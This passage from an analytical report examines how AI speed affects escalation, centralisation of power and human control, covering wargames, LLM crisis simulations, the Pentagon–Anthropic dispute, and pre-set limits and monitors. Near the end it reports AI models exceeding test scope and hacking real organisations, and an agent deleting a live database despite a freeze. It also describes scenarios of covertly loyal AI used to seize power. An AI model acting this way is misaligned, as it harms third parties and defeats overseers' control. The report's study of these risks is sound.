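| 5 | 2.5 times the first attack | 33% of the first attack |
| 10 | 6.2 times | 11% |
| 20 | 38 times | 1% |

Whether the fighting grows or fades depends entirely on whether each response is larger or smaller than the one before it. Responding faster doesn't change their relative size, but 20 responses that would take 20 days at one a day take 20 seconds at one a second.

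With daily responses, leaders who needed two days to recognise the pattern could cut both sides' response ratio from 1.2 to 0.8 when the force was only 1.44 times the first attack, and later attacks would then shrink. With one response a second, the exchange would be over before anyone had understood it. If the ratio is 0.8 from the start, speed helps, because the fighting fades within seconds. Speed therefore makes the rules chosen beforehand matter more.

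Two sides can end up with a ratio of 1.2 without wanting escalation if each intends to respond equally but overestimates the attack it received by 20%. People make this kind of mistake even in harmless settings. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill and colleagues had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers and told them to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by an average of 38% a turn, apparently because people feel their own push less than an equal push from someone else. A machine with a good sensor wouldn't make that mistake, but programmers could create the same bias by programming it to assume the worst when damage is uncertain.

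One side's restraint may not be enough to stop escalation. If one side answers with 1.5 times the force it receives, the exchange shrinks only if the other answers with less than two-thirds of the force it receives. So neither side's instructions alone determine the outcome, even if both sets work as intended. This supports the rival view's claim that speed may leave nobody in control.

The example leaves out physical limits. Armed forces run out of missiles, and a missile that flies for ten minutes can't take part in an exchange that lasts 20 seconds. A flash war is therefore easier to imagine with cyber-attacks, radar jamming or drones at close range than between armies hundreds of miles apart. The example also leaves out the effect of speed on the ratio, which can rise if people have no time to dismiss false reports, or fall if fast defences stop attacks before they do any damage. There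 is no well-documented case so far of automated weapons setting off a spiral between two states, so most of the direct evidence comes from games.

### Wargames with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame about a future confrontation in Asia between China and the US and its allies. Players acted as the governments and could choose how much autonomy to give their military systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve. A side that switches its weapons to automatic in effect warns that it may not be able to hold them back. This is a kind of commitment, but it also removes a chance to correct mistakes.

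Wong and colleagues thought that crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking them means killing people. According to DefenceTalk's summary, they also argued that deterrence used to be mainly about people trying to understand other people, and now involves other kinds of understanding too. For example, one side's software may have to interpret the other side's, and a program looking for targets may not recognise a pause that a person would see as an offer to stop.

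The wargame was exploratory, and the organisers of such games have to decide how the imaginary machines behave. The result shows that unintended escalation is plausible under one set of assumptions, but does not measure how likely it is. Wong and colleagues recommended more wargames with other scenarios.

Researchers at CSIS ran a later set of crisis simulations in early 2023 as a randomised controlled trial, varying how much players knew or believed about a rival power's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy. Players generally tried to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools regardless of the rival's AI capability.

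That is some evidence that merely knowing a rival has AI doesn't make people reckless. It doesn't contradict the RAND result, though, because the CSIS games tested how people respond to a rival's AI, not what happens when two automated systems respond to each other faster than people can.

### Crises played by language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human players with language models. In each simulation, copies of the same model ran eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, from waiting or negotiating to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyber-attack.

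All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and several built up their arms even from the neutral start. Nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that hadn't had the usual training to follow instructions and behave safely. All five are now long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about today's models.

Later work showed that the choice of model matters. For a 2025 benchmark of foreign policy decisions, Jensen and colleagues at CSIS tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less escalation when advising China or Russia than when advising the US or Britain.

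A language model's instructions also affect how readily it escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated the 2024 experiment with two simple changes that an ordinary user could make, and these substantially reduced escalation. They concluded that it was too early to call for restrictions on language models in national security. It may be fairer to conclude that whoever configures the model has a lot of influence over how readily it escalates, so the result is reassuring only if that person is careful.

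Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose what to signal and what to do, which allowed it to bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model gave in or withdrew, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply.

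Payne's most relevant result is that GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when it knew the game had a deadline. It won 75% of those games. In open-ended games, it was fairly passive and won none, so a test without a deadline would have made it look far safer than it was. But the deadline was for winning the game, and the models could still reason at length on every turn, so the result doesn't show how they would act with only seconds to respond.

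### What simulated crises can show

Simulations can help identify ways a crisis could go wrong and compare models or instructions under the same conditions, but they are a poor guide to how often real crises would go wrong. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, despite many crises, so a simulation in which countries use them 95% of the time leaves out something that restrains real leaders. A simulated nuclear war also has no consequences for the model, which may respond as if the scenario were fiction or a game it should win.

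In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The models' responses were quite similar to the experts' overall but differed on particular actions. The models also barely changed their behaviour when told that they were simulating players with extreme views, such as strict pacifists, so they may miss the effect of an unusual leader. An article in War on the Rocks argues for calibrating AI players and running carefully controlled games many times, so that conclusions don't rest on anecdotes.

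Almost none of these experiments varied speed, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. In the 2024 simulations, each turn represented a day, however quickly the model answered. To test the idea of a flash war directly, researchers could give two automated systems fixed rules, change only the time between responses, and let human supervisors try to intervene. Until someone does this, the case that flash wars could happen rests on reasoning, one exploratory wargame and an analogy with stock markets.

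### What the US and China have agreed

States can also agree in advance to keep people involved in some decisions. Schelling thought it sensible for enemies to cooperate against surprise attack. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, reprinted in *Daedalus* in 2005, he describes such cooperation as compatible with a national military policy, "not a renunciation of it".

The clearest commitment so far covers only nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The affirmation is not a treaty, and neither side gave up much by making it, since neither president is likely to want a machine to make that decision. A broader US-led declaration on military AI from 2023 isn't binding either, and China hasn't endorsed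 it.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House and China's State Council published nearly identical wording, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These arrangements cover communication and don't limit what either side's systems may do. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

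Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

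China's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions or any agreement about them. Neither government seems to have published a text, and neither has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting.

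Even Bessent's version could mean very different things. If people must be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, an Aegis ship that fires by itself at an incoming missile might break the agreement. If only "major" actions count, the ship is probably allowed to fire, but so are many of the small automated responses that could build up into a large exchange. "Involved" is also ambiguous. It could mean that someone must approve each attack, or that it is enough for a commander to have set the conditions months earlier or for an officer to spend 20 seconds on each name.

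It would also be hard to check whether either side was keeping its word. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from outside whether a missile battery will wait for a person's approval before firing, and a crew can change that setting in moments. Detailed records of human approvals would help a little, but armed forces would be reluctant to show a rival how they make decisions.

The incident channel may do more good in the short term, because it doesn't depend on checking anyone's software. If a drone fires by mistake, one government can quickly tell the other that it didn't order the attack. The other government may not believe this, but it has another explanation to consider before it responds. That could easily stop an exchange that unfolds over hours or days, but not one that lasts 20 seconds, unless both sides had already programmed their systems to pause.

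## Who ends up setting the objectives and limits?

Trump and Xi may have agreed that people should be involved in military decisions, but not on which people. Faster machines could move decisions in a firm, an army or a government from the people on the spot to their leaders, or to the company that trained the machines.

### Hayek and the person on the spot

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for local decisions in 1945. He was answering Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a central board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could collect the knowledge it needed. Much of that knowledge concerns a particular place and moment, such as which lorry is about to make a trip half empty or which shop has stock to spare, and some is skill that people can't put into words. A clerk could report the half-empty lorry to the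 board, but the lorry would probably have left before the board replied.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralised decisions by turning more local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and by letting one office process far more data at once. A shopkeeper used to know her stock and customers better than any distant executive, but Walmart's headquarters can now analyse detailed sales data from its stores.

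### When central ownership pays

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each of the three puts effort into something that no contract can fully describe, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They divide the proceeds, and each one's share depends partly on what they could have earned without the others. A manager who owns her café could still earn something if she fell out with headquarters, so she keeps more of what her effort produces and has more reason to make it.

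But headquarters may be able to make the same effort more valuable by running the cafés together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this gain from coordination λ. If λ is 1.5, coordination makes a manager's effort worth 50% more. Local autonomy, *a*, is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain without headquarters.

Let *v* be what her effort adds when she and headquarters run one café. If she owns the café, her incentive to make the effort includes *v*/6 + *av*/2. If headquarters owns both cafés, that part becomes λ*v*/6, and the rest of her incentive stays the same. (The fractions come from the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing joint gains.) Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + *a*/2, which simplifies to

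λ > 1 + 3*a*.

If she could obtain 20% of the value on her own, *a* is 0.2 and λ must exceed 1.6. Central ownership can be better even below that threshold, because it always gives headquarters more reason to invest.

All this assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If it can't, as Hayek thought, owning both cafés doesn't help it coordinate them, so local ownership is better in the model however valuable coordination would be. The condition applies again once AI can record the managers' knowledge and send it to headquarters.

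Speed matters because headquarters can coordinate only as many cafés as it can keep track of in each decision cycle. If there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can handle *K* of them, central ownership is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

In a chain of 100 cafés with *a* still at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle only ten cafés could justify taking over only if coordination made effort 12 times as valuable, which is hardly plausible. The threshold falls to 2.4 times if headquarters can handle 50 cafés, and to 1.2 times if it can handle all 100. So a faster headquarters could justify taking over even if coordination became no more valuable.

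The model is about who should own the cafés if the aim is the largest total gain. It doesn't predict whether a headquarters will take control when that would be wasteful but profitable for itself. Owning the cafés also isn't quite the same as setting their objectives, but it is close, because an owner can decide whatever the contracts leave open.

### Cookies and superstores

Some of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's best examples date from the 1980s. Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that a shop manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers at headquarters then decided what each store would stock and how much of it.

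At Mrs. Fields, shop staff still did the baking and could respond to a rush of customers within minutes, but headquarters had largely chosen the response. Quick local action is therefore compatible with central control over objectives, and may even depend on it if local staff have no time to think.

Single-shop businesses' share of US retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. This decline fits the model, but chains may also have grown because they could buy in bulk, and a large chain can still leave its managers a lot of freedom. It would be more useful to know how often managers are allowed to overrule the software, and whether that changes when a firm adopts better AI.

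### Mission command and other reasons to decide locally

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to centralise decisions overall, but they discuss several forces that work against this. AI systems learn from past data, so they may handle rare situations badly. Local managers may do better when conditions change quickly. Laws can require a doctor or pilot to make certain decisions, and people may want a human judge to sentence them. AI can also give local managers knowledge that only headquarters used to have. For example, a café manager with a good AI assistant might see regional trends.

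Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act by itself. A drone in combat may have only milliseconds to react. These time limits are a reason to decide a machine's reactions on site, but not necessarily its objectives. Headquarters can write the drone's rules months before it takes off.

Armed forces have a stronger argument for leaving discretion to people on the spot. Under mission command, which many Western armies teach, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, but lets them decide how. Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that engineers can cross the river. If the enemy destroys the bridge at ten, the order is useless, but a captain who knows the reason for it can start looking for another crossing without waiting for permission. This is especially useful if the enemy is jamming her radio or has just bombed headquarters.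 Boyd similarly called for units that could act together with few explicit messages.

AI could undermine mission command, in which senior officers set the objective and subordinates decide how to achieve it, by making it easier for senior officers to interfere. A general who can watch live video of one street and order a strike from the same screen may be tempted to make decisions that belong to a captain. When the Air Force took over such decisions from Patriot batteries in 2003, the batteries could no longer respond in time to a fast missile. But the same technology could also give the captain the general's view of the wider battle, so that she needs less direction from the general.

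A drone that replaces the captain may keep working when the radio fails, but if it only follows fixed conditions, whoever wrote them has all the discretion. A more capable AI agent might understand what the bridge was for and look for another crossing, if commanders trusted it with that much freedom.

### Officials with fast AI workforces

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, extends the argument about central control from firms to countries. She told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that AI could let very small groups do work that now requires the cooperation of many people. Anyone who wants to stage a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs thousands of willing helpers, and what those helpers will tolerate limits what leaders can attempt. An obedient AI workforce would remove that limit. Its owner could also expand it quickly by paying for more computing power,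 whereas hiring and organising people is slow and difficult.

In one of Hadshar's scenarios, a head of state has the government's AI systems trained to be loyal to him instead of to the law. When he cancels an election, AI has already replaced many of the officials who might have objected. In another, the head of an AI company secretly makes its models loyal to himself and then sells them to the government. Both men gain power by setting the systems' objectives, the first as a customer and the second as a supplier.

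She also fears that events could move too fast for society to understand them, which would be a particular problem for checks and balances that work at human speed. If a ministry takes 60 days to carry out an order and a court takes 30 days to block it, the court stops the ministry halfway. If an AI workforce carries out the same order in two days, the ruling comes four weeks too late. The court may be able to restore a cancelled payment, but it can't recover a deleted archive or bring back someone who died because of the order.

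Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, objected that much of this is familiar, since factory owners grew powerful during the Industrial Revolution and large companies already influence politics, and that AI hasn't yet made either problem obviously worse. Hadshar largely agreed. If AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her case for more extreme concentration depends on a forecast that AI will eventually do most or all human work.

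A second objection is that courts, legislators and journalists can use AI as well. Faster investigators might catch abuses that people now miss. Hadshar answers that the rich will be able to afford far more AI labour, and that some developers will have much better systems than others. Whether that happens depends on how access to AI develops, and strong competition between developers would make it less likely.

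I find a third objection more persuasive than either

 of these, because it doesn't depend on forecasts about AI. Speed defeats only the checks that let officials act until somebody stops them. If a ministry can't spend money until the legislature has voted, a faster ministry just waits longer. Lawmakers could therefore protect some checks by requiring approval first, at the cost of slowing down useful work too. But this helps only if the people and machines that carry out orders will refuse to act without the approval, so it matters a great deal who decides what government AI systems will refuse to do.

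### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of War and Anthropic fought over this question in 2026. In his January strategy, Hegseth wrote that speed wins and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a contract, a supplier can't forbid any use that the law allows.

Anthropic already had its own limits on how Claude could be used. The fullest public record of the dispute is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its remaining restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous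 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's reason for the ban on autonomous warfare was mainly technical. Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, suppose officials may lawfully read 300 million records, but each analyst can read only 200 a day. Reading them all would take 6,000 analysts about a year. The shortage of analysts protects most people's privacy even if no law does, and AI could remove that protection without any change in the law.

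The department's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, which he said belonged to the president and the public, not to technology executives. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that armed forces face too much uncertainty if a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

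Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also had practical worries. He said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a ban. If so, the department would have needed a company's approval during an operation, which is a poor arrangement when decisions must be made in minutes. The two sides could have avoided this by agreeing on exceptions beforehand. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, though Amodei had since told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

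On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that the company was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

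### Who controls which layer

The dispute is easier to follow if we separate four layers of control:

| Layer | Who controls it | What they can do | What weakens their control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | Shape what each new model tends to do or refuse | The department tests each model and can reject it |
| Contract | Anthropic, the department and its contractors | Forbid particular uses | Anthropic can't see or block a forbidden use |
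| Deployment settings | The department and its contractors | Choose the model's tasks, data and tools | The model may refuse some tasks |
| Law | Congress, the president and the courts | Forbid a use whichever model performs it | Laws are slow to change and may not anticipate new uses |

Anthropic's two bans existed only in the contract. According to evidence the government didn't rebut, Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and can't read the department's prompts. The version of Claude for national security users includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic doesn't receive the scores.

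Training gives the company more lasting influence. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Each new model also goes through a new round of training, and a department that wants the latest capabilities eventually has to switch to a newer model.

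Anthropic shapes a model's objectives and limits through training, before the model is used, but does not supervise its decisions during use. Whether training reliably produces the intended behavior is a separate problem.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin saw no reason to think Anthropic would do so, and noted that Michael had emailed the company a day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

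The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which had refused in April to suspend the label during the lawsuit. On 25 September the court upheld the label, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The 2–1 decision involved a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, even with good intentions.

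Anthropic had stressed that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Both points are correct, but the first concerns control over deployed models and the second concerns control over new ones. Lin argued that many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, so Anthropic's role in training didn't make it a special threat. That seems right, and it suggests that the department should test new models carefully and avoid depending on any one company. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer emphasised trust more, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

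The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government was retaliating against Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was responding to a rejected contract term. Michael's memo gives some support to both views, since it describes the risk as increasing when Anthropic insisted on its terms and again when the company aired the dispute in the press.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since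 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The label under the 2018 law remains in force for now.

The timing shows the problem with slow checks. Several agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's order, but Lin's first ruling came 27 days later. By then, customers and contractors were already reconsidering their ties to Anthropic. Trump did this with a social media post and obedient officials, without needing an AI workforce.

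### When the customer can change supplier

Nobody in these cases disputes that the department may buy its AI elsewhere. Anthropic's lawyer pointed this out, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In May, the department increased the number of approved suppliers of advanced AI on its most secret networks from one to eight, as Kane and Chaudhry reported.

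A single supplier can stop a customer from doing something by refusing, but if there are eight suppliers, all of them have to refuse. Even if each had a 90% chance of insisting on a given limit and decided independently, the chance that all eight would insist is only 43%. In practice, their decisions aren't independent, because suppliers watch one another and could be encouraged by one company's success or frightened by another's punishment.

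A supplier has more leverage while it is hard to replace. As an invented example, suppose a limit costs the customer 10 a year, switching costs 20 once, and the replacement model is worth 5 a year less. Switching would pay for itself in four years, or in two if the replacement were equally good. If the replacement were worth at least 10 a year less, switching would never pay for itself. The government behaved as if Claude was hard to replace. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Maven was reportedly still running Claude when the war on Iran began the day after his order. In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new and more powerful model, while the government was still defending the ban in court.

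The customer's leverage extends beyond its own purchases. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue alone by billions of dollars. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she reads the ruling correctly, a supplier that insists on limits risks much more than losing a contract.

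Employees may be harder to replace than their companies. People working at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers compete with it. If enough engineers at every supplier refused to help with a particular use, the department couldn't avoid them by switching suppliers. But Hadshar's argument applies here too, because engineers will lose this leverage if AI can do their work.

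A supplier can usually control which uses it sells its own model for, at least until the customer leaves, but it can't control what the customer does with another company's model. Anthropic kept its two bans and lost the department as a customer, and the department can still seek the banned uses from eight other companies. Only the law can bind all the suppliers at once. If Congress wrote either ban into law, "any lawful use" would no longer include the banned use. Until then, the department largely judges for itself what is lawful, subject to review by courts, which took seven months to reach opposite results about a single supplier.

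## Can people keep control by setting limits in advance?

A law can forbid a use of AI no matter which company supplies the model, but for permitted uses people need limits that still let a machine act quickly. Under one proposal, an accountable person approves a class of reversible actions in advance. The machine can then take any action in that class without further approval, but must wait for a person before doing anything else.

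### Approving a class of actions

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes in detail how people can set limits in advance for software security. A person defines an "action envelope", the set of things a machine may do without asking, and is accountable for the results. People check a sample of the machine's actions afterwards. If an action falls outside the envelope and can't wait for approval, the machine can't take it.

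The organisation must be able to undo any action the limits allow within a tolerable time. Suppose a security program detects someone trying thousands of stolen passwords. It may block that internet address for an hour, because an innocent customer would lose only an hour's access, but it must not delete the customer's account.

Ghanem also considers how much harm a mistake would do, whether a person would have time to review the action, whether there is an independent check, and whether an attacker could manipulate the machine's information. A program that looks for weaknesses may therefore attack an isolated copy of a company's network on its own, but it needs permission for each attack on the live network. Only people may change these limits.

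An accident in 2025 shows why the ability to undo damage can matter more than an explicit instruction. An AI coding agent deleted a live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. A backup saved the data, and the vendor then separated the agent's workspace from live data.

Letting machines act freely can bring large benefits. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws without human help. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws, at an average cost of about $152 a task. If such systems work on test copies, their mistakes do little damage, so having people approve each step would mostly waste time.

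Ghanem argues for the proposal but does not test it in an experiment, and leaves each organisation to decide how much harm or delay it can tolerate. The proposal therefore depends heavily on who makes those decisions.

### Confidence thresholds and restraint

White applies similar thinking to war, where far fewer actions are reversible. Commanders would set how confident a system must be before it acts on its own. White wants them to require near-certainty in an unclear crisis short of war, and to accept less certainty in a fast defensive battle where delay could be fatal. When the system is uncertain, it should default to a defensive or non-violent response, or to "silent standby".

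A simple calculation supports varying the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *M* the harm from ignoring a real threat, and *W* the harm from acting on a false one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when

*p* > *W* / (*M* + *W*).

Suppose a warship in battle detects what may be a missile. If ignoring a real missile would cost 100 and firing at a harmless object would cost 25, the ship should fire once the probability that the object is a missile exceeds 20%. In a peacetime standoff, a mistaken shot might start a war. If that raises the cost of firing at a harmless object to 9,900, the threshold rises to 99%.

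The calculation works only if the system's confidence is accurate. If it reports 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time, it makes ten times as many mistakes as the commander expected. One reader replied to White that a confidence score reflects training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that other people chose months or years earlier. That is a good objection, because a commander who picks the threshold still controls only part of the decision.

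White also wants teams that try to fool their own side's systems, and random audits in which staff reconstruct by hand how a machine arrived at its plan. Both seem sensible, though White cites no tests of either. Holding a system back can also be risky, since a missile battery on standby can't stop an incoming missile.

### The most a fast system can lose

The worst-case loss from a malfunction is

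actions per second × loss per action × seconds until someone stops it.

If a system takes 50 actions a second, each action can lose $200, and a person needs 120 seconds to stop it, the loss could reach $1.2 million. A rule that pauses the system after 1,000 actions takes effect in 20 seconds and caps the loss at $200,000.

The cap also holds as the system gets faster. At 500 actions a second, losses would reach $12 million before a person who needs two minutes could step in, but the pause would still limit them to $200,000.

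However, a system that paused after every 1,000 actions would stop 180 times an hour even when it was working perfectly, and staff would soon restart it without checking why it had stopped. A practical cap has to measure something that stays low in normal operation, such as money at risk or the number of orders that match no customer's request. The cap also has to be connected to the system, which Knight Capital's account limit was not. Each action needs its own size limit too, because a cap of 1,000 actions gives little protection if a single action can lose $5 million.

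Counting actions doesn't help when even one would be too many, as with launching a nuclear missile. Whether an action can be reversed can also depend on who is affected. An hour without internet access is a nuisance for a shopper but could kill a patient in a hospital. Ghanem accepts that physical systems, where people often can't undo an action, would need separate treatment. Aegis crews accept an irreversible action when they let their ships fire automatically, because waiting could be worse.

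A cap can also fail when many systems go wrong together. If 500 companies use the same faulty model and each has a cap of $200,000, they could lose $100 million in total without any company exceeding its cap. The total could be higher if the systems worsen one another's losses. Nobody can pause every company's AI agents the way an exchange can halt trading. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

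Using a second AI system to check the first may help less than expected. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 5% of cases and the checker misses 10% of mistakes. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of cases end in an undetected mistake. But suppose both fail only in the hardest fifth of cases, where the agent is wrong 25% of the time and the checker misses half of those mistakes. Averaged over all cases, their failure rates are still 5% and 10%, but undetected mistakes are five times as common, at 2.5%.

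Ghanem argues that AI models are likely to share blind spots in this way because they learn from similar data. He cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues (2026) with programs written by different models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Conventional tools that test for specific faults don't share the models' blind spots, but they find only the faults their designers anticipated.

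### Losing control while the rules stand

People can lose control even if nobody removes or weakens a limit. This can happen if the objective omits something important, as when Wiener's factory owner forgot to consider demand. The lender's agent from the start of this report could reduce arrears by restructuring loans so that borrowers owe nothing for a year. Each restructuring might be permitted and reversible, but the manager wanted the borrowers to pay. More automatic checking wouldn't help, as with the sell program in the Flash Crash, because the written objective itself is wrong.

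Circumstances can also change faster than people revise the rules. If a company reviews its rules every 90 days, people consider a change in circumstances 45 days after it happens, on average. At 50 actions a second, the system takes about 194 million actions in that time. In war, a threshold that suited a battle could be dangerous after a ceasefire. Commanders could make rules expire unless somebody renews them, although people may also come to renew them out of habit.

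Rivals may learn the rules and exploit them. If a bank automatically approves transfers below $10,000, a thief can take $990,000 in 100 transfers of $9,900. An attacker can also put a system out of action by deliberately triggering its safety pause. White worries that an enemy could plant false signals to provoke a system into acting. A system that holds back by default is harder to provoke, but an enemy may only need to confuse it to keep it on standby.

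Secret or randomly varying limits are harder to exploit. But like the secret Perimeter system, a secret limit does little to deter a rival, so armed forces may have to publish some rules and hide others.

### When the system doesn't follow its objective

Even a good, up-to-date rule is little use if the system doesn't follow it. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers had turned off the usual cyber safeguards, so this rate can't be used to estimate how often a released model would do the same.

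Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents that are harder to classify. Testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' computers. The people who set the limits had therefore misinformed the models about their situation. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both the company's security and the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

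These incidents also show how slow checking afterwards can be. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three of the four incidents. It found the other, from January 2026, more than six months after it happened. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

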